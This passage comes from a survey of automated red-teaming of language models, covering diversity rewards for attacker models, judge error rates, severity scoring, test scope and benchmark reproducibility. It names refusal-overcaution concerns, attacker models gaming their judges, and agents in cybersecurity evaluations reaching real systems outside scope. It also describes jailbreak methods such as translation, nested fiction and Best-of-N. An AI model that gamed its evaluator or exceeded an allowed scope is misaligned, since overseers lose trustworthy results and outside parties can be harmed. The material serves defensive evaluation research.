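Hong and colleagues tested an objective that rewards novelty, using a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters as the attacker and a classifier to score replies for toxicity. Against two instruction-following models, this objective produced more toxic replies and more varied prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning. Making the attacker's output more random affected variety much less than rewarding novelty did. A more random attacker can still return to the same few prompts, whereas the novelty reward depends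 on a record of what the attacker has already tried.

The attacker also found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2, for which Meta had reported a toxicity rate of 0 per cent on a standard test. However, some of the published examples look like mistakes by the classifier. For example, it gave a 94 per cent probability of toxicity to a reply telling the user that, as a language model, they could not become a doctor. Rewarding novelty can lead an attacker to find a variety of classifier errors as easily as a variety of weaknesses in the target model.

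OpenAI tried to make the attacker vary its tactics as well as its wording. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, first had a language model produce a wide range of goals, each with its own test of success. They then trained an attacker to write a series of attacks on each goal, while seeing its earlier attempts. From the second attack on, the reward was

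$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{diversity}} \times R_{\text{length}}, \qquad R_{\text{diversity}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\, \mathrm{sim}\big(s(p_t),\, s(p_T)\big)$$

Here $p_T$ is the newest attack, and $s(p)$ is the embedding of an attack $p$ after the program removes the part that reflects the goal. Without that step, two attacks with different goals would look different even if they used the same trick. The length term discourages the attacker from padding its prompts with irrelevant text to make them seem original.

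Multiplying the success and diversity scores prevents the attacker from ignoring either one. Suppose an exact copy of an earlier attack scores 1 for success and 0 for diversity, while a new attack scores 0.5 and 0.4. Adding the scores would rank the copy higher, at 1.0 to 0.9, but multiplying them ranks the new attack higher, at 0.2 to 0.

The table gives the results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. A higher style diversity means more varied tactics.

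| Attacker | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 0.67 | 1% |
| Trained for success only | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity rewards | 0.21 | 69% |
| Several steps, general diversity reward | 0.38 | 86% |
| Several steps, style diversity reward | 0.48 | 79% |

OpenAI's method kept attacks much more varied than success-only training did, but they succeeded moderately less often. However, this success rate counts any reply that a moderation model classified as unsafe. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the attacks had achieved their assigned goals, the two multi-step methods succeeded only 3 per cent of the time. The attacker mostly did not use the varied goals that the first stage supplied. In a separate test on prompt injection, where only achieving the assigned goal counted as success, the style version succeeded 35 per cent of the time. Results also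 varied a lot between training runs.

Later work has found similar trade-offs. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on past attacks encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity term slightly lowered success on familiar kinds of goals and raised it on unfamiliar ones. With other settings, the same term made training collapse. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that most methods for making an attacker's word choice less predictable did not make its attacks more diverse, and concluded that the reward probably has to measure strategies.

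PIPETTE applies that idea by breaking attacks down into reusable components, such as a claim that the user's task is already finished, and giving an extra reward for a successful attack that the known components cannot account for. After training on the resulting attacks, agents failed on at most 10 per cent of adaptive attacks in AgentDojo. PIPETTE also changes how the agent trains, so this figure alone does not show how much the greater variety of attacks helped.

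### Archives of attacks

Another remedy is to decide in advance what kinds of attack the search should find. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid with ten categories of harm along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The program repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a prompt at random from the grid.
2. It picks a different cell, favouring those whose prompts are weak.
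3. A language model rewrites the prompt to suit the new cell's harm and style.
4. If the result is too similar to the original prompt, the program discards it.
5. The target replies, and a judge model compares the reply with the one that the cell's current prompt drew.

If $A(z)$ is the prompt in cell $z$ and $x'$ is the new one, the update rule is

$$A(z) \leftarrow \begin{cases} x' & \text{if the judge finds the reply to } x' \text{ more unsafe} \\ A(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

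A strong prompt can therefore replace only the prompt in its own cell. It can also be a starting point for prompts in other cells, and the search did worse when Samvelyan and colleagues prevented this.

After 2,000 rounds against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, about 92 per cent of the prompts in the grid worked. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity check in step 4, the figure rose to 99 per cent, but the program had reused effective prompts across many cells. Word overlap between prompts, measured on a scale where 1 means identical, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. A full grid therefore may not contain 100 different attacks. The program also files each prompt under the requested style without checking that the rewritten prompt has that style.

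The grid makes the search spend time on every category its designers listed, which a novelty reward does not, but it has no cell for kinds of attack they left out. *RainbowPlus* (2025) and *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) continue this line of work, and *RainbowPlus* still describes balancing variety and success as a persistent challenge. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) uses no grid and groups prompts by how compatible their texts are. This removes the designers' categories but may separate prompts that work for the same reason.

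### Counting texts, strategies and faults

Evaluators can measure variety by the distance between texts, the number of strategies or the number of faults found in the target. Distance between texts is the easiest to compute, but the result depends on the kind of distance. In two of the three conditions in Tava's follow-up, the embedding distance between attacks on the same goal fell by almost half. The distance based on shared three-word sequences hardly changed, because even similar attacks rarely share three words in a row. An evaluator who used only the second measure would have missed the loss of variety. Beutel and colleagues found that attacks from the curiosity method scored as fairly diverse but looked "fairly uniform to the human eye".

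Counting strategies requires someone to define them, and a simple count ignores how often each one appears. Suppose 910 of 1,000 successful attacks use one strategy and nine others account for 10 each. The count is ten, the same as if every strategy had 100. *ASPIRE* (2026) uses the Gini–Simpson index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen attacks belong to different categories. If $p_k$ is the share in category $k$, the index is

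$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

It is 0.17 for the uneven set and 0.90 for the even one. ASPIRE also reports entropy, which is more sensitive to rare categories.

The categories can also bias the result. *AutoPI* (2026) generates prompt injections from a taxonomy and measures coverage with the same taxonomy, so it could score well just by following its own list. As a check, it also measures embedding distances after replacing the goals and names in each attack with placeholders. It compares equal numbers of attacks from each method, since a larger sample tends to cover more categories. Strategy counts and embedding distances can still disagree. In one of Tava's runs, the mix of strategies became more even while the attacks within each strategy grew more alike.

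Neither measure shows how many faults the attacks exposed. Suppose the chatbot's filter does check only the first 500 words. An attacker model could write 1,000 prompts that open with recipes, rental contracts or cricket reports and end with the same question about the murderer. The texts would be far apart, and a clustering program might find 20 strategies, but a developer could stop them all by making the filter check the whole message. Conversely, two prompts that differ by one word could exploit separate faults. One might misspell a name that the filter blocks, while the other names a sequel that the developer's instructions don't mention.

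Repetition also delays the discovery of other faults. If a share $r_j$ of the attacker's successes comes from fault $j$, and successes are independent, the expected number of faults among $n$ successes is

$$F_n = \sum_j \big[1-(1-r_j)^n\big]$$

If ten faults each account for a tenth of an attacker's successes, 100 successes would almost certainly expose all ten. If one fault accounts for 99.1 per cent of successes and the other nine for 0.1 per cent each, 100 successes would expose about two. Repairing the common fault and running the attacker again may therefore expose more faults than collecting another 100 successes.

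Ordinary software testing already counts each distinct fault once. *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026) counts a failure once per test run, however many times the run triggers it. These failures are server errors, which a program can recognise. When a language model reveals a secret, however, the output doesn't show which fault was responsible, so someone has to investigate.

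### From an attack to a diagnosis

Experts often start with a partial explanation of a model's weakness. Someone who suspects that the chatbot recognises only direct questions will write an indirect one, and a success supports the theory. But human attackers don't always have a theory. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), a study of people who attack language models, describes a manual activity that depends on teamwork and an "alchemist mindset", with curiosity and fun among the main motives. Experts who do have a theory can also be too attached to it to try other attacks. A person who thinks the problem is indirect questions is unlikely to try pasting in a recipe. An automated search might find the recipe by chance, but someone would still have to explain why it worked.

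To explain the recipe attack, an evaluator can first shorten the prompt to find out which parts it needs, then change one feature at a time. Each version needs many runs, because the same prompt may work on one run and fail on the next. The results might look like this:

| Version of the prompt | Successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Recipe, then the question | 80 |
| Train timetable of the same length, then the question | 79 |
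| Recipe cut to 300 words, then the question | 4 |
| The question, then the full recipe | 5 |

The timetable works as well as the recipe, so the subject of the text doesn't matter. Cutting the recipe stops most attacks, so length matters. If long messages weakened the developer's instructions, the attack should have worked with the question at either end. The last row shows that it rarely worked with the question at the start, which suggests that the filter is responsible instead. The four or five remaining successes suggest that the chatbot occasionally gives the name away for some other reason.

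Changing one feature at a time can mislead evaluators if a prompt exploits two faults. A prompt that is too long for the filter and also misspells a blocked name would still work after the evaluator removed only one of these features. Testing combinations of changes avoids this but requires more runs.

The evaluator can then group other successful prompts by how they respond to the same changes. All 1,000 long prompts should fail when the question comes first, whether they contain recipes or sonnets. Grouping prompts this way comes closer to counting faults than grouping them by wording does, but it requires many more queries.

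The last step is to repair the model and test it on new attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,500 prompts against Llama 2, trained the model to refuse 1,200 of them and tested it on the other 300. The attack success rate fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent. When they reran the whole search against the repaired model, the attacks succeeded 39 per cent of the time. The 300 test prompts came from the same search as the training prompts, against the same old model, so they probably shared many of the same patterns. The repair helped, but it was much less complete than the first test suggested. A repaired model should also still answer harmless requests, and Llama 2's scores on two tests of general ability hardly changed.

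### Explanations written by models

It would save a lot of work if the attacker model could explain why its attacks succeed. Language models readily produce such explanations, but the explanations can sound reasonable and still be wrong. For example, the attacker model might incorrectly say that the recipe made the chatbot treat the conversation as a cookery lesson.

Evaluators already rely on automated descriptions of attacks, including those that Claude wrote when Anthropic sorted Anvil's attacks into strategies. A program assigned Tava's strategy labels by matching each attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions, and no person checked the labels. Experts did check results in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), where they audited a sample of reported vulnerabilities to estimate how many were false, and the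 researchers measured how often each one could be triggered again. Both checks help to establish that an attack works, but they would not show whether an explanation of why it works is correct.

An explanation should at least predict what happens when the prompt changes. The cookery theory predicts that a train timetable would fail, and the experiment in the table would refute it. An evaluator could show a model the attack and its explanation, ask for such predictions before running the tests, and compare the model's accuracy with that of a model shown only the attack.

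A stricter test would be to plant known faults in a system and ask the model to diagnose attacks that exploit them. If it identified 15 of 20 planted faults, a developer would have some idea of how far to trust its next explanation. That figure might still overstate the model's accuracy, because faults that people know how to plant are probably easier to recognise than those they have never thought of.

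## Control over scoring, scope and use

Evaluators must establish that an attack worked before they can explain why. In an automated evaluation, a judge usually decides this, and the attacker pursues whatever the judge rewards. Suppose the judge in a test of the publisher's chatbot sometimes scores a harmless reply, such as "The gardener behaves oddly in chapter three", as if it named the murderer. An attacker that learns from these scores may keep asking about the gardener instead of finding ways to make the chatbot name the murderer.

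### How a small error rate can swamp the result

The share of reported successes that are false grows as real successes become rarer. Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and 10 succeed. A judge that catches 90 per cent of successes and mistakes 1 per cent of failures for successes will report about 109 successes, of which 9 are real.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is

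$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

If the target never fails, the measured rate is simply the FPR. An evaluator who knows both error rates can work backwards:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

In the example, this recovers the true rate of 0.1 per cent. But when attacks rarely work, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the estimated FPR. If the evaluator had estimated the FPR as 1.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the corrected success rate would be negative.

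A judge's errors can also look smaller than they are. *ATTCK-R* (2026) estimates that its judge wrongly counts 12 per cent of failures as successes and misses 15 per cent of successes, and it puts the expected error in the success rate at about 2.5 percentage points. By the formula above, the error is that small only if the true rate is between about 35 and 54 per cent, where the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. With the same judge and a true rate of 5 per cent, the measured rate would be about 16 per cent.

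A judge's error rates can also differ between targets. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies about 80 per cent of the replies from each correctly. The measured success rates are still 60 and 46 per cent, because the judge counts more failed attacks on the first system as successes and misses more successful attacks on the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook an unusual kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour.

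### Optimising against the judge

Evaluators often count a goal as broken if the judge flags any reply to it. If the judge has a false positive rate of 1 per cent and its errors are independent, 63 per cent of goals would look broken after 100 replies each, even if the target never failed.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests 100 times each to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model, without any jailbreak. A check for refusal phrases counted a success on all 50 requests, a trained classifier on 80 per cent of them, and a language model with a scoring rubric on 50 per cent. An informal manual review found success on about 42 per cent. Repeating the requests probably did expose a real weakness, but its apparent size depended heavily on the judge.

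Training an attacker on the judge's scores also distorts which prompts the attacker writes. Suppose a question about the novel's sequel makes the chatbot name the murderer 5 per cent of the time. With the judge from the first example, this question earns a reward on about 5.5 per cent of attempts. A question about suspicious gardeners never makes the chatbot name the murderer, but the judge wrongly flags 20 per cent of the replies. The attacker will therefore learn to ask about gardeners, and the measured success rate will rise from about 5.5 to 20 per cent while the true rate falls from 5 per cent to zero.

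*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides some evidence that this happens in practice. One of the attacks it examined, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the reply that a judge considers most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. They also found no clear tendency for people to rate replies as more harmful as the attacks progressed.

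Developers can add rules to close loopholes. When Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red on jailbreaks, they rejected attacks that already contained the harmful material and only asked the target to translate or reword it. They also rejected attacks that did not resemble a plausible conversation. Such rules only help with loopholes that someone has noticed. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, the attacker learned a shortcut, making a simple, generic request that often produced the kind of output it was supposed to obtain.

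Nguyen and colleagues recommend using one judge to guide the attack and a different one for the final count. This is sensible, but it works only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes.

### StrongREJECT and later tests of judges

Exaggerated success rates are an old problem in jailbreak research. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43 per cent of the time. Most of the replies were vacuous or incoherent.

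Souly and colleagues then paid five people to label 1,361 replies from four models, took the median label for each reply and compared it with the scores of several automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases overrated the replies by an average of 0.48. It also tended to rank the attacks in the opposite order from people, with a correlation of −0.39. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, overrated the replies by only 0.01 on average. It gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages two ratings, one for how specific the reply is and one for how convincing it is.

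Part of the explanation is that jailbreaks can make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to ordinary multiple-choice questions and gave the altered questions to GPT-4o. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals of harmful requests tended to lower its score the most. A check for refusals counts such a jailbreak as a success even if the reply is too muddled to use.

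Some researchers still judge whether an attack succeeded by checking the response for refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues compared that check with two other judges, using eight attacks on three small models. For three of those attacks, the table shows the share of requests on which each succeeded.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Model with StrongREJECT's rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
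| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the worst according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the replies to translated requests and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English. The classifier scored fictional scenes much lower than the rubric did and translation much higher, so the judges differed in more than strictness. The rubric's figures are also uncertain, because nobody had checked this version of the judge against human judgments and the language model used as the judge had also written the persuasive prompts.

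Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, checked six judges against human labels. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3 per cent of 400 replies, and on 95.2 per cent of another 330 that included no outright refusals. StrongREJECT came second on both sets. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives one overall verdict, was 85.5 per cent accurate on the second set, but more than a third of the replies it flagged as successful jailbreaks were not. Only 73 of the 330 replies were successes, so a judge that flagged nothing would have been 78 per cent accurate.

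Even JADES makes too many mistakes to measure rare successes. It wrongly flagged 5.8 per cent of failures as successes in the first set and 3.9 per cent in the second. At the lower rate, it would add about 390 false successes to the 10 real ones in the 10,000-attempt example. Some failures are easy to judge, so there might be fewer false successes in practice, but there would need to be far fewer before the real ones stood out.

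*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four judges averaged less than 60 per cent accuracy, when guessing would have scored 50. Yet one of the four, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3, agreed with people on 94.8 per cent of 97 replies in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), and all five of its errors overstated the attack's success.

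The difference probably comes mainly from how the researchers chose the replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged, which removed the obvious refusals. Every harmless reply in the set had therefore already fooled one judge. The near-random result is weak evidence of judges' accuracy on ordinary replies, but it is relevant to attacks that search for flagged replies, because those attacks also produce a sample that a judge has already flagged.

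The paper also contradicts itself on how many of the 6,642 labelled replies were harmful. It gives the number as 1,437, which is 22 per cent, but states the share as 78 per cent. If 1,437 is correct, nearly four out of five of the StrongREJECT judge's flags were false. This is a much worse result than in Souly and colleagues' original test, which did not select replies from thousands of attempts.

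### Rules, people and panels

A rule works well when success leaves an exact trace, like Crucible's signed tokens, though it can still miss successes. A program that searches a chatbot's replies for a secret code, for example, might miss a reply that spells the code backwards. A rule works badly when the trace is only loosely connected to success, as when any reply without a refusal phrase counts as a success.

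Model judges are also better at deciding whether a definite event occurred. In *SynChain* (2026), a judge read logs of AI agents' actions and agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 runs. All four errors were false positives. *ASPI* (2026) measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between models and people was 0.905 on whether a prompt injection had succeeded and 0.540 on how useful the agent's work was. People also agreed with one another less on usefulness, with a kappa of 0.505 compared with 0.775 on injection success.

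Automated judges are usually tested against human reviewers, but reviewers don't always agree with each other. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two annotators agreed on 76.0 per cent of 288 outputs, while a model judge agreed with one annotator on 82.3 per cent and with the other on 81.2 per cent. If all their errors were independent, these figures would fit a judge that was right 94 per cent of the time and annotators who were each right 86 per cent of the time. But an ambiguous output can mislead the judge and both annotators in the same way, so the judge may be less than 94 per cent accurate.

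Using several reviewers can reduce the effect of individual mistakes. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) describes a procedure in which four experts score every reply separately, and calls it accurate but too expensive for large evaluations. An expert running a fixed test of 200 prompts can write down in advance what a successful reply to each one must contain, and then read every reply. Both steps are harder when an automated attacker writes new prompts and sends thousands of them.

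A common compromise is to have people check only the replies that a judge flags. This removes false positives but does not recover successes that the judge missed. In the 10,000-attempt example, the judge missed one success, which is among the 9,891 unflagged replies. A reviewer who read 500 of those at random would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding it.

Panels of model judges, like the three that reviewed attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, help only if the judges make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this by measuring the fourth judge's accuracy on replies that the other three had got wrong. Its accuracy dropped sharply, in one case to 17 per cent, whereas with independent errors it would have been about as accurate on these replies as on any others. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. A panel therefore needs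 checking against human judgments as much as a single judge does.

The paper's more useful suggestion is to collect several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If 20 per cent of flagged replies are real successes, one flag means only a 20 per cent chance that the attack worked. With five flags, the chance that at least one is real rises to 67 per cent if the errors are independent, but someone still has to check which replies are real successes.

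### Severity and disputed harms

A correct verdict that an attack succeeded does not show how serious the success is. In 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks related to hacking. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The provisional level comes from adding scores on four scales:

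- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different hacking tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0. A judge that only checks whether the model found the flaw would count both as successes.

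Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. For example, they might raise it if a narrow technique revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software. This discretion is useful because the scores are added together, so a jailbreak that offers a small gain and is easy to find could get the same total as one that offers a large gain and is hard to find.

An automated attacker can help measure breadth by trying a technique on many tasks. Discoverability is harder to score. Anthropic scores a technique zero for discoverability if finding it takes months of specialist work, but an automated attacker might find the same technique in a day. The right score would then depend on whether criminals have an automated attacker that capable.

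For some harms, people disagree about whether the model failed. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported on a red-teaming event at that year's DEF CON hacking conference. The organisers defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model's published documentation, and participants had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to cause it. Even with that definition, judges worked through the weekend to assess every report by hand. CSET concluded that automation suits clearly bounded exercises, but that deciding what counts as a failure or a harm is often subjective.

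An evaluation can also overstate danger if its list of goals includes harmless requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activities from an earlier benchmark. They found that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one and clearly allowed answering two, while the other seven were borderline. Even a perfect judge of compliance would have counted answers to the harmless questions as successful attacks.

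### Setting and enforcing the scope

PGD keeps an altered image within the permitted limit by projecting it back after every step. An attacker that works through email or a web browser has no such guarantee, and it may reach systems that nobody meant to test.

Suppose the publisher wants to test an agent that answers readers' emails. It might permit attacks on a copy of the agent and ten test inboxes, but not on the company's mail server. The attacker may write emails but not guess passwords. The test stops after 500 messages per goal, or immediately if the agent writes to an address outside the test. The test network also blocks all outside mail, so a mistake in the other rules does no damage.

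In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in their cybersecurity evaluations had reached real organisations' systems. These evaluations tested the models' hacking capabilities rather than attack generators, but both kinds of test need some of the same precautions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recommends telling the model which systems are in scope, and says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped. Anthropic's prompt had wrongly told the model that it had no internet access and had not limited where it could look.

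Clear instructions help, but the evaluator should not rely on them alone. A model may misunderstand its situation, and one trained to succeed may get around a rule that the judge does not check. Isolation still works in both cases, if someone has tested it.

An expert who runs a fixed list of prompts knows what the test will send and can remove anything dangerous first. The replies can still vary, and an agent may act on them, so even a fixed test needs isolation. Experts who improvise can exceed the limits, as those who used helper models did in the comparison with Anvil. People can usually recognise a real system they did not expect to reach and ask before going further, but the evaluator has to provide a contact.

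### Refusals and misuse

An attacker model may refuse to help with a legitimate test because a request to attack a system looks much the same whoever makes it. According to Anthropic's severity proposal, the safeguards on Fable 5 block requests for penetration testing and red teaming, which Anthropic classifies as high-risk activities with both defensive and harmful uses. The company expects to keep blocking them until it has better ways to give access only to known good actors.

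An attacker model's refusals can make the target look stronger than it is. Suppose the attacker refuses 40 of 100 goals and succeeds on 30 of the other 60. Its success rate is 50 per cent on the goals it attempted, but an evaluator who counts refusals as failures would report 30 per cent. The refusals are also likely to fall on the most dangerous goals, where the evaluator most needs a result. Evaluators should report refusals separately and retry the refused goals with another attacker.

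Judge models can also refuse, so Mu used one without the usual safeguards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test any proprietary models, partly because submitting harmful requests for judgement often led to account suspensions. Outside researchers can use uncensored open-weight models instead, while a developer can switch off the safeguards on its own model, as Anthropic can for Anvil.

The same freedom makes a strong automated attacker dangerous if someone steals it or uses it without permission. It could attack other companies' systems as readily as the ones it was built to test. Human experts can also misuse what they know, but someone with access to an automated attacker could quickly make a thousand copies and run them all at once.

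The findings also need protection, because publishing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it can make it more severe. On Anthropic's scale, a technique known only to a trusted reporter can score zero for discoverability, while a public one gets the full score.

Souly and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing forbidden questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so publishing a model's replies would reveal little that was not already available. But such questions cannot be used to test whether a jailbreak provides expert-level help that is unavailable elsewhere, the kind of help that would earn the highest score for capability gain. Testing for that requires more dangerous questions and reviewers who are qualified and trusted to read the answers.

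## Reproducing and comparing results

Suppose an evaluator reports that an attacker model got the publisher's chatbot to reveal the murderer in 40 of 100 novels. Another team could check this result in three ways, and it may pass one check but fail another. The team could replay the attack by sending the saved prompts again, much as Anthropic does with Anvil's replay library. It could rerun the attacker model from scratch to generate new prompts. Or it could test the conclusion that the chatbot is easy to attack, perhaps with a different method.

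Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, provide evidence on all three. They attacked Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, on 100 harmful goals. One attack was a search that assembled prompts from a pool of 30 sentences. They ran it three times with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). Their stored attacks were identical every time, but at most 2 per cent of the search's final prompts matched between any two runs.

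The reruns still broke mostly the same goals. The search succeeded 74 per cent of the time, and the correlation between the goals that two runs broke averaged 0.62. At that success rate, two runs would get the same result on about 85 of the 100 goals, compared with about 62 if their results were unrelated. Each run would break about seven goals that the other did not.

Replaying an attack exactly can also support a wrong conclusion. A filter that blocks improbable text stopped every prompt containing a stored string of odd characters, but none of the fluent prompts from the search. A test that replayed only the stored attack would make the filter look perfect every time. A guard model, which screens prompts and replies, cut the search's success rate from 74 to 3 per cent. But an attacker model that rewrote its own prompts got past the guard 19 per cent of the time, using a thirtieth of the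 search's budget.

### What changes between runs

Even replaying saved prompts may not reproduce the same replies. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 700 saved prompts again with the target set to choose the most probable token every time, and 6.3 per cent of the replies differed. When two tokens are almost equally probable, tiny rounding differences determine which one is chosen, and these differences depend on which prompts the computer processes together. The judge, at its least random setting, also changed its verdict in 4.7 per cent of 6,474 pairs of identical calls.

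Evaluators can control most sources of variation when all the models involved have open weights. They control fewer when a company runs the models.

| Source of variation | Open-weight models | Commercial services |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of replies | Evaluators can fix the settings, but small differences remain | The provider controls the hardware and may restrict the settings |
| Random seeds of the attack | Evaluators can save them | Evaluators can save their own, but different replies may redirect the search |
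| Attacker, target and judge versions | Evaluators can keep the weights | The provider can change or withdraw a model |
| System instructions and filters | Evaluators choose them | The provider may hide and change them |
| Query budget | Evaluators choose it | Evaluators choose it, within the provider's limits |

If a replayed attack fails against a commercial service, an outsider often can't tell whether the original result was wrong or the provider has since changed the target. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tested a role-play template from a public website. It worked on 90 per cent of goals against Vicuna and on none against GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They thought OpenAI had probably blocked the template because it was popular.

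Evaluators also make different choices about settings they do control. Nguyen and colleagues compared a rewriting attack with one that uses nested fictional scenes. Rewriting's success rate was 32 percentage points higher than the fictional-scene attack's when rewriting could draw up to 25 replies per goal and the other attack drew one, but 50 points lower when each could draw up to five. The second test also replaced rewriting's five separate searches with one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

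In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four attacks with five seeds each. Success rates usually varied by at most 20 percentage points between seeds, but in one case they varied by 50. The test had only ten prompts, so each prompt accounted for ten points.

The judge's randomness had an even larger effect. Crescendo, an attack that unfolds over several messages, succeeded on 86 per cent of prompts with a deterministic judge, but on only 32 per cent with a more random judge and a rule that ten consecutive verdicts had to be "harmful". A judge that flags a borderline reply 90 per cent of the time will flag it ten times in a row only 35 per cent of the time.

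To reproduce a judge's verdicts, evaluators need to save everything the judge sees and its settings, as well as its weights. *SoK* (2025) reports that one benchmark's judge gave success rates 71 to 87 points apart on the same saved replies, depending on whether researchers showed it the original harmful request or the attack prompt.

### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

AutoAttack avoids many of these differences for image classifiers by fixing its settings in advance. Two benchmarks from early 2024 tried to do something similar for language models. One of them, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work. One overlooked choice, the maximum length of the target's reply, could change an attack's success rate by up to 30 per cent when the judge only looked for refusal phrases.

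HarmBench contains 510 harmful goals, 400 in text and 110 involving images. Researchers may tune their methods on 100 of them but not on the other 410. The evaluation has three steps:

1. The attack method writes prompts for each goal.
2. The target writes replies of up to 512 tokens, always choosing the most probable token.
3. A classifier decides whether each reply counts as a success.

HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the target clearly tries to do what was asked, even if it writes code that doesn't work. This keeps a model's incompetence from being mistaken for good safeguards. A HarmBench success therefore differs from a success under StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing the reply is.

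JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful goals with a harmless one on the same topic, to detect models that refuse too much. For each submitted attack, it stores the prompts, replies, verdicts, settings and number of queries. It also fixes the target's system instructions and limits replies to 150 tokens by default. It does not standardise the attack code, because Chao and colleagues wanted attackers to adapt to each defence. JailbreakBench is therefore most useful for replaying stored prompts, and HarmBench for running the attacks again, although HarmBench later released its prompts too.

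Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B as their judge because it has open weights and agreed with human experts on 90.7 per cent of 300 examples, about as often as GPT-4 did. HarmBench's classifier agreed on only 78.3 per cent, although it had scored higher than all the alternatives on HarmBench's own validation set. A judge's accuracy on the data its developers used to select it is evidently a poor predictor of its accuracy on other data.

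The original scores are now out of date, but they show that standardising each benchmark does little to make results comparable between benchmarks. GCG succeeded against Llama 2 7B 31.8 per cent of the time in HarmBench and 3 per cent in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute their lower GCG scores mainly to harder goals and a stricter judge. The different reply lengths may also have contributed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats safety scores as evidence that depends on the testing protocol, which seems right.

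Researchers now often take only the goals from the benchmarks and choose their own targets and judges. Alotaibi and Ahmed used all 100 harmful goals from JailbreakBench with a StrongREJECT-style judge, while Monteuuis and colleagues used a small subset with Llama Guard. Two papers that report results "on JailbreakBench" may therefore have used different goals, targets and judges.

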